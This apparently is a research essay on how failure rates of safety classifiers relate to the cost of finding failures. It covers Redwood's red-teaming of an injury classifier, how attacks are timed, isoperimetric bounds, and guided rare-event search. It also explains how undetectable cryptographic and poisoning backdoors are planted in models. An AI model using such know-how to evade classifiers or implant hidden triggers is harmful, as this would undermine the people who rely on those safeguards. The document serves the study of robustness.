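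Redwood timed the final classifier only against kinds of attack it had trained on, including the unassisted one. In the published abstract, Ziegler and colleagues claimed greater robustness only to those attacks. They also wrote that researchers found more egregious failures than contractors did, partly because the two groups used different heuristics. Timing the researchers against both the baseline and the final classifier would have come closer to a held-out test.

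#### Problems with the training data

Ziegler thought Redwood had updated its classifier too rarely. Surge AI had described a plan to retrain the model whenever attackers found new tricks, but Redwood updated it only once while collecting tool-assisted rewrites. Many contractors found a simple tactic that worked and used it repeatedly, so the 4,904 rewrites probably covered far fewer kinds of failure than one would expect from that many. Retraining after each small batch of rewrites would have blocked the familiar tactics and pushed contractors towards new ones.

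He also expected frequent updates to help keep the classifier from relying on telltale signs of an attack. If it already blocks everything that looks like an attack, the only attacks that get through look like ordinary stories. These have no attacker's style to spot, so a classifier trained on them has to learn something about injuries instead.

The instructions were also a problem. Redwood had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so they naturally moved towards borderline injuries, and Ziegler did not blame them for it. He thought Redwood would have had a better chance of eliminating the worst failures if it had paid contractors for the most egregious ones they could find and given them better tools for finding them.

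#### Model size

Ziegler told Habryka that larger models would learn more from each adversarial example. He also argued that because a larger model costs more to build, a developer could spend much more on adversarial training without greatly increasing the total cost.

Ziegler and colleagues likewise expected a larger classifier to do substantially better, because many of the failures came from a small model not understanding the text. But they thought the same kind of problem would remain, since even the best models of 2022 failed to understand many things that people understand, and an attacker would only have to describe injuries more obscurely.

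The poor fit on the held-out rewrites supports part of this reply. If a model can't learn much from its adversarial examples, an experiment with it can't show how much a model would gain by learning from them. Ziegler therefore said that Redwood had not demonstrated a negative result, because its training choices could explain the disappointing outcome. The same reasoning applies to the positive result, the doubling: if the classifier learned little about injuries, what it learned about them can't explain much of the improvement.

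Ziegler was also unsure that Redwood would have learned what it wanted to know from a larger model. The team cared about future systems that might cause harm deliberately and competently, whereas the injury classifier failed whenever it didn't understand a scene. Redwood could have reduced those failures just by making the model more capable. He suggested a different task, in which only vividly described injuries count as failures and the final product is the generator. A very weak generator would then almost never fail, because it could describe an injury vividly only by accident. A generator capable of failing could probably also be trained not to fail.

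Habryka had hoped for far more than one doubling. Going from 13 minutes to about 220 hours would take ten doublings, and Redwood got one from three successive kinds of training data. This doesn't show whether the next doubling would have been harder, as Habryka suspected. Later rounds might instead have gone better than the first if Redwood had corrected the mistakes Ziegler listed.

### Comparing deliberate search with random sampling

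When Redwood announced its results, it said that finding a baseline failure cost $10,000 by random sampling and $8 with the tool, a saving of about a thousandfold. A commenter objected that contractors without the tool would also find failures far more often than random sampling would, so the comparison did not show how much the tool had helped. Ziegler, writing as dmz, agreed.

The later timings show that nearly all of the thousandfold saving came from replacing random sampling with people who knew what to look for. Contractors took 13 minutes to find a failure with the tool, at a cost of $8, and 20 minutes without it, which would cost about $12 at the same rate. Failures were therefore about 800 times cheaper to find with unaided contractors than with random sampling, and the tool made them 1.5 times cheaper again.

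After adversarial training, finding a failure cost a person about $16 with the tool or $27 without it. Redwood's random test found no measurable change in the failure rate, so random sampling still appeared to cost around $10,000 per failure. A person with the tool could find a failure for roughly 1/600 of the cost of random sampling, compared with about 1/1,250 before training.

These ratios compare failures in different kinds of text. The random sampler finds only failures that the generator would write by itself, while contractors could find failures in any text they could write. A developer who wants to know how often an ordinary user will see an injury therefore can't substitute a contractor's $8 failure for a $10,000 failure from random sampling. The ratios also leave out the cost of building the tool and of the months Redwood spent learning to run the attacks.

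The difference in severity between failures found by contractors and those found by random sampling is less of a problem than it might seem, because random sampling also finds borderline failures. Redwood printed four random failures, and the researchers considered only one clearly injurious, the line that mentions a character who has died. They found the others open to another reading or far from a direct description of an injury. A borderline failure that a contractor finds quickly is therefore not obviously less severe than one that takes many random samples to find.

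### How to time an attack

Many attempts to beat a classifier end because the attacker gives up or runs out of time. Statisticians call these observations censored, because the tester knows only that success would have taken longer than the time spent. Leaving them out makes a classifier look weaker than it is.

Suppose ten people each spend up to an hour attacking classifier A. Six succeed, after 20 minutes on average, and four give up at the end of the hour. Against classifier B, three succeed after 25 minutes on average and seven give up at the end of the hour. Including failed attempts, the attackers spent 360 minutes on A, or 60 minutes per success, and 495 minutes on B, or 165 minutes per success. By this measure, B is 2.75 times as hard to beat. If we averaged only the successful attempts, B would seem just 25% harder, because we would be leaving out the time spent by people who gave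 up.

Redwood divided total time by successes, so its figures include the time that contractors spent on failed attempts. If the chance of success is the same in every minute, this is the standard statistical estimate of the average time to a success. When nobody succeeds after T hours, we can still be 95% confident that the average is more than about T/3, by the same reasoning as the rule of three for random sampling. Fifteen hours of unassisted attack on the final classifier without finding a clear-cut failure would have put the average above about five hours, supporting Ziegler's guess of at least several hours.

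The chance of success isn't constant, however, because attackers learn. Suppose someone takes five hours to find a trick, then uses it 19 more times at five minutes each. Their average is about 20 minutes per failing input. The five-hour figure is more relevant to a developer who must prevent even a single failure, or who will notice the trick and block it. The average matters more if attackers can keep using the trick undetected. Contractors in Redwood's trial had whole days to learn a classifier's weaknesses, and Ziegler reported that many of those who produced the training data repeated their tactics, so the published averages may be a poor guide to how long a first failure takes. Researchers could measure this directly by recording when each new tactic appears, or by retraining the classifier as soon as someone finds one.

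Redwood calculated its intervals by resampling individual attempts, which treats a hundred attempts by one contractor much like single attempts by a hundred contractors. If some contractors are much faster than others, the intervals are too narrow as a guide to what a new group of people would achieve. Resampling contractors, with each person's attempts kept together, would fix this, although the intervals might become very wide with a small group. Publishing each contractor's times would also help, because a developer worried about determined attackers should care more about the fastest contractor than the average one.

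A classifier can also become harder to beat by blocking more text, so a fair trial has to compare classifiers that block the same amount of harmless text. Redwood did this by matching the thresholds. The final classifier blocked slightly fewer harmless test sentences than the baseline, so the extra 13 minutes did not come from stricter filtering of ordinary stories.

Finally, the times depend on what attackers can see. Redwood's contractors could check the score after every change, so if an edit lowered it from 0.4 to 0.1, they could tell that the edit was worth keeping even though the classifier would still block the text. If they had seen only whether the text passed, they would have had to make several more edits without knowing whether any of them had helped.

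## What theory says about the link between failure rate and search cost

If a classifier starts failing a tenth as often, a random sampler needs ten times as many draws on average to find a failure. A deliberate search might become ten times harder, slightly harder, or no harder, depending on where the failures lie and what an attacker can learn while searching. In a few idealised cases, the change in difficulty can be calculated exactly.

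### The nearest failure behind a flat boundary

The simplest case is image recognition, where the size of a change to an input is easy to define. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) compared how often a classifier fails on randomly corrupted copies of an image with the distance from the original to the nearest image the classifier gets wrong.

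A classifier receives an image as a list of n numbers. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each number, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Suppose the classifier is linear, meaning it compares a fixed weighted sum of the n numbers with a cut-off. Its failures around a correctly classified image are then all the points on the far side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. Let d be the distance from the original image to that boundary.

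Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. However many numbers the image contains, that part is a single normal random quantity with standard deviation s. The failure rate p is the chance that it exceeds d, so

p = Φ(−d/s),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −s · Φ⁻¹(p).

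The minus sign makes d positive, because Φ⁻¹(p) is negative whenever p is below one half.

| Failure rate under noise | Average random draws per failure | Distance to the nearest failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 2.33s |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.09s |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.72s |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 4.26s |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 4.75s |

From the first row to the last, the failure rate falls ten-thousandfold while the distance only doubles. The tail of a normal distribution thins out so quickly that moving the boundary back slightly removes most failures. For very small p, the distance grows roughly as s√(2 ln(1/p)).

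The nearest failure is also much closer to the original than a typical noisy copy, which lies about s√n away. Ford and colleagues give an example with the small photographs in CIFAR-10, each made up of 3,072 numbers. If s is 0.1 and a linear classifier fails on 1% of noisy copies, a typical copy lies about 5.54 from the original, but the nearest failure is only 0.23 away. The distances differ so much because nearly all of the noise points in directions that bring the image no closer to the boundary.

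Even in this ideal case, a distant failure can take no more effort to find than a near one. An attacker who can see a linear classifier's score can change each of the 3,072 numbers slightly in turn and work out the direction of the boundary from how the score responds. This takes 3,073 queries whether the classifier fails on 1 in 100 noisy copies or 1 in a million, and the attacker can then cover any distance in one step. Distance would determine effort if each step were limited in size, as when someone edits a text one word at a time and each edit moves the score by about the same amount.

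### The formula applied to Redwood's failure rates

Filtering with Redwood's baseline classifier reduced injuries from 2.4% of outputs to 0.003%. For these two rates, the formula gives

−s · Φ⁻¹(0.024) ≈ 1.98s and −s · Φ⁻¹(0.00003) ≈ 4.01s.

An 800-fold fall in the failure rate would therefore only double the distance. Doubling it again would require the rate to fall by a further factor of about sixty billion.

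This illustration does not model the injury classifier, because story text is not Gaussian noise. Redwood's rates describe sentences written for many thousands of different prompts, so there is no central text to measure from and no noise scale s. The distance would also be a poor guide to how long a person needs to find a failure.

Redwood found that attacks took twice as long after adversarial training, but the match with the doubled distance is presumably a coincidence. The doubled distance corresponds to the 800-fold fall in the failure rate, which came from filtering. Between the baseline and the final classifier, the estimated failure rate fell only from 3.0 to 2.2 per 100,000, which by the formula increases the distance by about 2%. Even a fourteenfold fall, roughly the largest compatible with Redwood's random test, would increase it by only 15%.

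The formula also does poorly at predicting the effect of filtering on attackers. With no filter, an attacker needs only the few seconds it takes to type a sentence about an injury. Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline filter, so filtering far more than doubled the search time.

### Failure sets of any shape

The boundaries of neural networks aren't flat, but a theorem about Gaussian noise holds for failures of any shape. Let E be any set of failing inputs and let p, below one half, be the chance that a noisy copy of an image lands in E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues take from a 1975 paper by Christer Borell, states that

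median distance from a noisy copy to E ≤ −s · Φ⁻¹(p).

A half-space reaches this limit exactly, so the defender's best case is a flat boundary, which keeps failures as far from the typical noisy copy as their probability allows. If a classifier fails on 3 in 100,000 noisy copies, at least half of the copies have a failure within 4.01s, however the developer trained the classifier. More generally, the share of copies with a failure within distance t is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + t/s). At the same failure rate, at least 97.5% of copies have one within 5.97s.

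The inequality limits how far noisy copies are from the nearest failure, but the original image can be much further away. Suppose a classifier fails on every image more than 57.1s from a particular CIFAR-10 photograph and on no others. Noisy copies are usually about 55.4s from the original, and about 1% are beyond 57.1s, so p is 1%. A typical noisy copy is then within 1.7s of a failure, but the original is 57.1s from one, about 25 times as far as with a flat boundary. An attacker usually starts from a clean image, so experiments are needed to find out whether real classifiers have failures close to clean images.

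Similar limits hold for some distributions other than Gaussian noise. *Three Standard Deviations Suffice While One Does Not* (2026) uses Michel Talagrand's inequality for lists of random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. These lists are slightly more like text than Gaussian noise is, because they consist of separate choices. The inequality implies that if a convex region (one without dents or holes) contains a share p of the lists, at least half of all lists lie within 4√(ln(2/p)) of it. As p falls from Redwood's higher failure rate to its lower one, this limit rises from 8.4 to 13.3, or by nearly 60%.

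However, real failures need not form a convex region, and a very reliable classifier has a very small set of them. *Large Deviations Principle for Isoperimetry and Its Equivalence to Nonlinear Log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2025) reports that, in general probability spaces, the neighbourhoods of exponentially small sets behave fundamentally differently from those of sets with appreciable probability. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) uses related assumptions for mixed populations and for data in which each item depends on the one before, but it studies how smoothly a model can fit its training data. These results don't set a limit on how long an attacker needs to find a failure.

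### Experiments on images

Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. For each test image, they found the noise scale at which the network failed on 1% of noisy copies. If the boundary were flat, the nearest failure would be 2.33 times that scale away from the image. They then searched for the nearest failure by following the network's gradients, which show how to change each pixel to make an error more likely. For most images, the distance to the failure they found was close to the prediction.

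A search gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure, since it may miss a closer one. When Ford and colleagues added noise of scale 0.08 to a picture of a panda, the network labelled 1 in every 1,000 noisy copies a miniature poodle. The formula puts the nearest image with that label at a distance of 0.246 from the original, and the search found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the search found a failure at 0.024, which the network labelled an indri, a kind of lemur. A typical noisy copy was about 31 from the original.

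They also used CIFAR-10 to compare training on images with added Gaussian noise to adversarial training, in which a program rather than people found the harmful changes. Both made the networks more tolerant of noise and moved the nearest failures further away, but noise training improved tolerance more and adversarial training increased the distance more. The adversarially trained network also fit the formula least well, because its nearest failures were further away than the formula predicted from its noise tolerance. This resembles a milder version of Redwood's result, since adversarial training did more against a deliberate search than against random errors.

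Ford and colleagues instead argue that robustness to noise and robustness to adversarial examples should improve together. In all five networks they studied, the distance from noisy images to the nearest failure was already close to the isoperimetric limit. A network at that limit can't push failures further away without failing less often in noise. They attributed most of the adversarially trained network's gain in distance on noisy CIFAR-10 images to its lower error rate in noise.

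Their argument is strong when the random failures and the attacks both come from small changes to the same image. It is weaker for other distributions, as some of their own results show. On a benchmark of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%, but accuracy on the images with the most severe contrast change fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. A developer who measured random failures only on those images would have concluded that adversarial training made the network much worse.

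They found a clearer exception in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial training made it harder to find small pixel changes that caused errors, but it made errors under random noise more common. Under Gaussian noise of scale 0.3, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to treat each pixel as either black or white, which cancels small changes but not large ones.

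An attack can also become harder while the model still fails on the same inputs. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had made gradients useless to attackers, and none reduced errors in Gaussian noise. Other researchers had already broken these defences with better searches, so the defences had raised the search cost only for attackers who relied on the original gradients.

#### Leaving the range of ordinary inputs

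Random tests and attacks can also give different results because attackers may use inputs that would never come up in a random test. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied this with a network that had to decide whether a curve crossed itself. A program drew the curves, so the researchers could train the network on 66 million of them and calculate the right answer for any new one.

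The network classified 98.75% of fresh curves correctly. When an attacker could make pixel changes that were very hard to see, accuracy fell to 12.86%. When the attacker could only change the drawing program's settings, so that every image still showed a genuine curve, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. Most of the remaining failures were hard cases in which the curve nearly touched itself or barely crossed itself.

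Here the same network is very easy to attack if the attacker may alter pixels, but fairly hard to attack if the attacker may submit only genuine curves. The random failure rate of 1.25% on genuine curves is a reasonable guide to the second kind of attack, but it does not show how vulnerable the network is to altered pixels. Redwood's contractors could write whatever they liked, which is comparable to being allowed to alter pixels.

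### Triggers that give no hints

Failures can also be rare and about as hard to find as random sampling would suggest. Ziegler and colleagues give an example, which they call contrived, of a model that misbehaves whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input begins with 80 zeros. SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random, and changing one letter of the text scrambles the whole string.

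Someone who discovered this rule by inspecting the model would know that its failure rate is exactly 1 in 2^80, or about 1 in 1.2 × 10^24. They would still have no failing input, and no better way to find one than trying texts until one worked, because a text whose hash begins with 79 zeros doesn't help find one with 80. The search takes about 1/p attempts on average, the same as random sampling.

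Ziegler and colleagues wanted a trigger too rare to find by brute force but "common enough that it could occur in a large-scale deployment". Requiring 80 zeros makes the trigger far too rare to occur in deployment, since a system that handled ten billion inputs a day would meet one about once in 330 billion years. With 42 zeros, it would meet one about every 14 months. But a person who knew the rule could check hashes without running the model. At a billion hashes a second, they would find a trigger in a little over an hour on average.

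The example therefore works only against attackers who don't know the rule and have to run the model on every text they try. It still shows that a person can know a model is unsafe without being able to produce an input on which it fails. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need to use that kind of evidence too. A developer who knew the rule for this trigger could easily fix the problem by blocking every input whose hash begins with 80 zeros, without ever seeing one.

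The hash trigger also shows that a failure can be only a few edits away and still be very hard to find. Suppose each word in a 60-word passage can be replaced with any of 20 alternatives. Replacing exactly 11 words produces about 7 × 10^25 different passages, and we expect nearly 60 of them to have hashes that begin with 80 zeros. Almost every 60-word passage of this kind therefore has failures within 11 edits, but an attacker would have to check about 10^24 passages to find one.

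### Backdoors that need a key

A hash trigger is equally hard to find for everybody who knows the rule, but cryptography also allows triggers that are easy for one person to find and practically impossible for everyone else. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could secretly build in a backdoor and then sell applicants a small change that guarantees approval, such as changing the last digits of the amount requested.

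Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction adds a digital signature checker to an existing classifier. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature of that message. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the classifier's output. Otherwise, the output stays the same.

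The secret key lets its owner turn any input into a failure by computing one signature. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even with a full description of the altered one. Like most cryptography, this result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Past examples of backdoor failures don't help, because a signature on one message can't be used to sign another. The guarantee covers only the failures that the backdoor adds, so an attacker can still look for the original classifier's mistakes.

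Anyone who inspects this classifier may notice the signature checker. A second construction hides the backdoor from inspection too. It works for a type of network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed data and training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, nobody can efficiently distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even with access to all its weights and training data.

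This second backdoor has a weakness that the first one lacks. The key is a fixed change that the attacker adds to any input, so someone who has one altered input and its original can subtract one from the other and reuse the difference. The first failure is prohibitively hard to find, but finding more after that takes almost no effort. The average effort per failure would hide this difference.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that if a training method produced a perfectly robust classifier, with no adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could produce another in which every input has an adversarial example nearby, and no efficient test could tell the two apart. Neither random sampling nor timed attacks by people without the trainer's secret key would reveal a difference. A search cost measured in such attacks therefore applies only to attackers who know no more than the ones in the test.

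A defender can also use the same asymmetry. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Garg and colleagues, who used signatures to build classifiers that have adversarial examples no efficient attacker can find. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to disarm some backdoors without locating them. A developer can add random noise to an input several times and average the classifier's outputs, which removes the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. But the developer has to guess how large the attacker's changes will be, and too much noise makes the classifier less accurate.

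#### How such a trigger could get into a model

These backdoors exist because someone deliberately built them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that data poisoning, one common way to plant a backdoor, can't produce this kind. In data poisoning, an attacker adds training examples labelled according to a secret rule, so that the model learns to misbehave on any input that fits the rule.

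In the proof, if the poisoned model responds correctly to new inputs, its training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and use the resulting model to recognise triggers. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. They would need another method, such as tampering with random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues did. Kaneko notes that in 2024 Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic operations directly into a language model's weights.

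Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

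The theorem leaves open how hard it is to find a safety classifier's accidental failures. It assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, and Kaneko distinguishes learning the rule from finding a single trigger. It also concerns rules that someone is trying to teach, and accidental failures follow no such rule.

### What makes a rare failure easy to find

The failure rate is one of the things that affect a search. Suppose a filter passes any text about an injury if the text ends with three particular words in the right order, each from a list of 10,000. Only one of the 10^12 possible endings works, so an attacker who tries endings at random has a 1 in 10^12 chance of success on each try.

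If each of the three correct words lowers the filter's score a little, the attacker can find them one at a time in at most 30,000 attempts. If the score changes only when all three are right, the attacker may need up to 10^12 attempts. The failure rate and the failing inputs are the same in both cases, but only in the first can the attacker tell from the score that a guess is partly right. Hiding the score would make the search harder in a similar way.

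Kaneko tested a related kind of trigger, in which a model gave a fixed response only if every string in a set of one to ten appeared in the text. A search tool called Piccolo used the probability that the model assigned to that response to suggest likely triggers. A defender who started with these suggestions could learn the rule when it involved up to eight strings. With nine strings, some attempts failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did. This would fit a model whose probabilities become less useful for finding triggers as more strings are required, although Kaneko measured how many examples it took to learn the rule, not how long it took to find a trigger.

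Redwood's contractors had a score to guide them and tactics they could reuse. Adversarial training can lengthen the search by making the score less informative or blocking a familiar tactic, without changing how often the classifier fails on the generator's own sentences. Lowering the threshold removes some of the failing inputs, but the attacker can still follow the same scores and has to make more edits. The search would take about as long as random sampling only if near misses revealed nothing about where failures are and finding one failure didn't help find the next, and a low failure rate guarantees neither condition.

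## What guided search for rare failures shows

Random sampling needs about 1/p tests to find one failure. A search program can need far fewer if it can predict which inputs are risky or rank harmless results by how close they came to failure. Researchers have measured this reduction in simulated driving, image recognition and small language models. Their programs mostly searched among inputs that random sampling could also have produced, so the comparison with random sampling is fairer than in Redwood's trial, where contractors could write text the generator would never produce.

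### Learning from agents that fail more often

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested two kinds of AI agent. One drove a car in a simulator and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated humanoid body and failed if it fell over. Each test, called an episode, started from a randomly drawn condition, which was the track's shape for the driver and a standing pose for the humanoid.

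Uesato and colleagues' search relies on a failure predictor, a small neural network that estimates from the starting condition how likely the agent is to fail. The finished humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and its entire training took fewer than 300,000, so a predictor trained only on the finished agent would have had hardly any falls to learn from. They therefore used records from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell more often. They also gave the predictor the stage of training each episode came from, so that it could learn how the risk changed as the agent improved.

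To search for a failure, the program draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeats this with a new batch each time until the agent fails. The table gives the average number of episodes per failure, as the median and range across five separately trained agents.

| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Median saving |
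|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) | 3,100 times |

To find one humanoid failure, guided search ranks about 33 × 10,000 = 330,000 poses, three times as many as a random tester would need to draw. It still saves effort because a prediction takes almost no time compared with running the agent. Measured in hours, including the time to train the predictor, guided search was 27 times faster than random testing on driving and 61 times faster on the humanoid.

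Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting conditions on which the agent had failed during training. This took about 10,000 episodes for the typical humanoid agent. One of the five agents no longer failed from any of these conditions, though it still failed from others. It had apparently learned to handle those particular poses without losing the underlying weakness, which is also a risk with adversarial training.

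The driving agent had been trained on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, a method Uesato and colleagues call a hand-crafted form of adversarial training. This cut its failure rate on ordinary tracks about 20-fold, whereas Redwood's adversarial training had no measurable effect on random failures. Guided search still needed only about five episodes to make the agent crash. We can't tell how much the extra training had increased that number without running the same search on an agent trained only on ordinary tracks.

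#### When the predictor stops working

The predictor is useful only if weaker agents fail in the same kinds of situations as the final agent. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with an idealised case where the chance of failure is g(x) × h(θ), with g depending only on the starting condition x and h only on the agent θ. An agent that fails 100 times as often then provides 100 times as many examples for learning g. Even large errors in the predictor's estimate of h don't affect the search, because they multiply the predicted risk of every starting condition by the same number and leave the ranking unchanged.

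In this idealised case, guided search needs fewer tests than random testing by a fixed factor. If retraining divides the risk of every input by ten, the riskiest input also fails a tenth as often, and both kinds of search need ten times as many tests. The humanoid results roughly fit this case, since the number of tests needed varied about threefold across the five agents for both random and guided search. On driving, it varied more than 13-fold for random testing but less than fourfold for guided search. Five agents per task are too few to establish a pattern, but as the failure rate falls, the number of tests guided search needs may rise in proportion on one task and more slowly on another.

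If the final agent fails in ways that the weaker ones never did, the predictor ranks inputs by failures the agent has already learned to avoid. Guided search could then do worse than random testing, because it would keep skipping the inputs that make the final agent fail. This could happen if someone planted a backdoor late in training, or if adversarial training removed all the familiar failures and left only unusual ones. For estimating failure rates, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

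Redwood's classifiers seem to meet the assumption because the attacks that beat the final version worked nearly as well on earlier ones. A predictor trained on the baseline's failures might therefore have helped find failures in the final classifier.

### Finding one failure and measuring the rate

A failure predictor can also make it cheaper to measure how often an agent fails. In importance sampling, a tester draws risky inputs more often than they would naturally occur and gives each result a smaller weight to compensate. If a certain kind of track normally makes up 1 in 1,000 tracks and the tester raises this to 1 in 2, each crash on such a track counts as 1/500 of a crash. For n inputs, where p(x) is the natural probability of input x and q(x) is the probability with which the tester draws it, the estimate is

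F = (1/n) × (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the inputs that fail).

Someone who wants to find only one failure should keep testing the riskiest input. Uesato and colleagues show that the most precise way to estimate the failure rate is to sample each input in proportion to its natural probability times the square root of its chance of failure. This keeps moderately risky inputs in the sample, which matter because there may be a great many of them.

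To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, random testing needed 11,000 driving episodes or 510,000 humanoid episodes, while importance sampling needed 750 and 15,000. For the humanoid, the predictor cut the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,100, but the number needed to measure the rate by a factor of only 34. The reduction is smaller for the rate because an estimate must account for every weakness, while a search can stop after finding one.

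Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* what happens when importance sampling concentrates on one group of failures and neglects another. Suppose two groups of failures each make up 1 in 100,000 inputs. The tester draws mostly from around the first group and makes inputs in the second 1,000 times rarer than they naturally are. A test of 10,000 draws will then almost always miss the second group and give half the true failure rate. About one test in 10,000 will hit the second group, count that single failure as 1,000, and give a failure rate of about 10%. The estimates are correct only when averaged over many tests.

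Bai and colleagues avoid this by locating the most probable failure in each group and sampling around all of them. After finding one, their program excludes the region that failure covers and searches the rest. They prove that this works efficiently for certain networks if the inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions, but text follows neither.

Another way to run fewer tests is to count the failures that a fast stand-in model predicts, without running the real system. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, warns that most such estimates lack the guarantees a certification authority would want. Uesato and colleagues used their predictor only to choose the tests, so they counted only failures that occurred in the real system.

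Estimating failure rates with fewer test runs also makes it easier to choose between models. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in its training. Thirty-six of them never failed in random testing, so random testing could not rank them. The version chosen by importance sampling was over three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. The latest version was not the most reliable, because the failure rate had gone up and down during training.

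### Reaching a rare failure in steps

The driving and humanoid tests recorded only whether the agent failed. If a tester can also measure how close each input came to failing, multilevel splitting can reach a very rare failure through a series of less rare events. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied this technique to neural networks. For an image classifier, the measure of closeness is the score of the highest-scoring wrong label minus the score of the right one, and the classifier fails when this difference reaches zero.

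The program draws 10,000 random inputs and keeps the 10% that came closest to failing. Among these, the score of the input furthest from failing becomes the first level. The program copies the kept inputs until it has 10,000 again and makes many small random changes to each copy. It rejects any change that would take a copy below the level, and it accepts the others at rates that preserve the natural frequencies of the inputs. It then keeps the closest 10% of the new set, which represents the closest 1% of all inputs, sets a new level, and repeats the process until the level reaches an actual failure. Multiplying the fractions kept in each round gives the failure rate.

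With tenfold steps, a failure rate of p takes log₁₀(1/p) levels. For Redwood's injury rates before and after filtering, this gives

log₁₀(1/0.024) ≈ 1.6 levels and log₁₀(1/0.00003) ≈ 4.5 levels.

The 800-fold fall in the failure rate would therefore multiply the work by only about 2.8, if the score guides the search well and the random changes spread the copies properly. A real program can only run whole rounds, so it would run two before filtering and five after, which is 2.5 times as many.

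Estimating the rate to a fixed accuracy takes somewhat more work, because each level adds its own error. According to Bousquet, the lowest variance such methods can reach is p² log(1/p) divided by the number of inputs the program carries from level to level. That number must therefore also grow with log(1/p) to keep the relative error the same, so the total work grows with the square of log(1/p). Going from the higher of Redwood's two rates to the lower multiplies this work by about eight, while random sampling would need about 800 times as many draws.

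These figures describe how the work grows from a starting point that is already large. Webb and colleagues kept 10,000 inputs and changed each one 1,000 times, so a single round took 10 million runs of the network. Random sampling would find a failure with a rate of 0.003% after about 33,000 draws, so splitting with these settings would waste computing time at that rate.

Guided search is worthwhile when failures are much rarer. Webb and colleagues tested a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of the 500 properties it was supposed to satisfy. Multilevel splitting found a violation of all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Drawing ten billion random samples took about three minutes per property and found no violations for eight of the 172.

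#### When the steps do not help

If near misses give no clue to where the failures are, as with a trigger based on a hash, the program can't approach them in stages and is back to random sampling. If it makes too few changes to the copies, or the changes are too small, the copies stay close to the survivors they came from, and the population may miss whole groups of failures. Webb and colleagues needed more changes per round for small colour photographs than for handwritten digits. When they kept a quarter or a half of the inputs in each round instead of a tenth, the estimates for rare failures became less accurate unless they also made more changes.

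Applying this to the injury classifier would be difficult. A program could lower the classifier's score one level at a time, but someone would have to check after each change that the sentence still involved an injury. Redwood's contractors did something similar by hand. They didn't try to preserve the natural frequencies of sentences, so their work produced failing inputs but no failure rate.

Webb and colleagues also used the method to follow a digit classifier through training meant to make it robust. The training protected against changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also made failures rarer among changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3, robustness began to decline after about 20 passes through the data.

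### Language-model failures too rare to sample

Text is harder to search this way because a program can't change a word by a tiny amount. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the problem in small language models with one, two or four layers. They fed each model strings of random tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn from one of eight distributions, such as English words or Python code, and asked how often the model's first choice for the next token would be a particular rare one.

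Wu and Hilton found the true frequencies by running each model on about 4.3 billion random strings. They chose target tokens that came up between once in 100,000 strings and once in a billion. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model, and that many random runs would usually not have produced the target.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They calculate which input tokens would raise the target's score, draw strings that contain more of those tokens, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. If the search finds inputs that produce the rare output, the tester gets both those inputs and an estimate of the output's rate. If it finds none, the estimated rate is zero.

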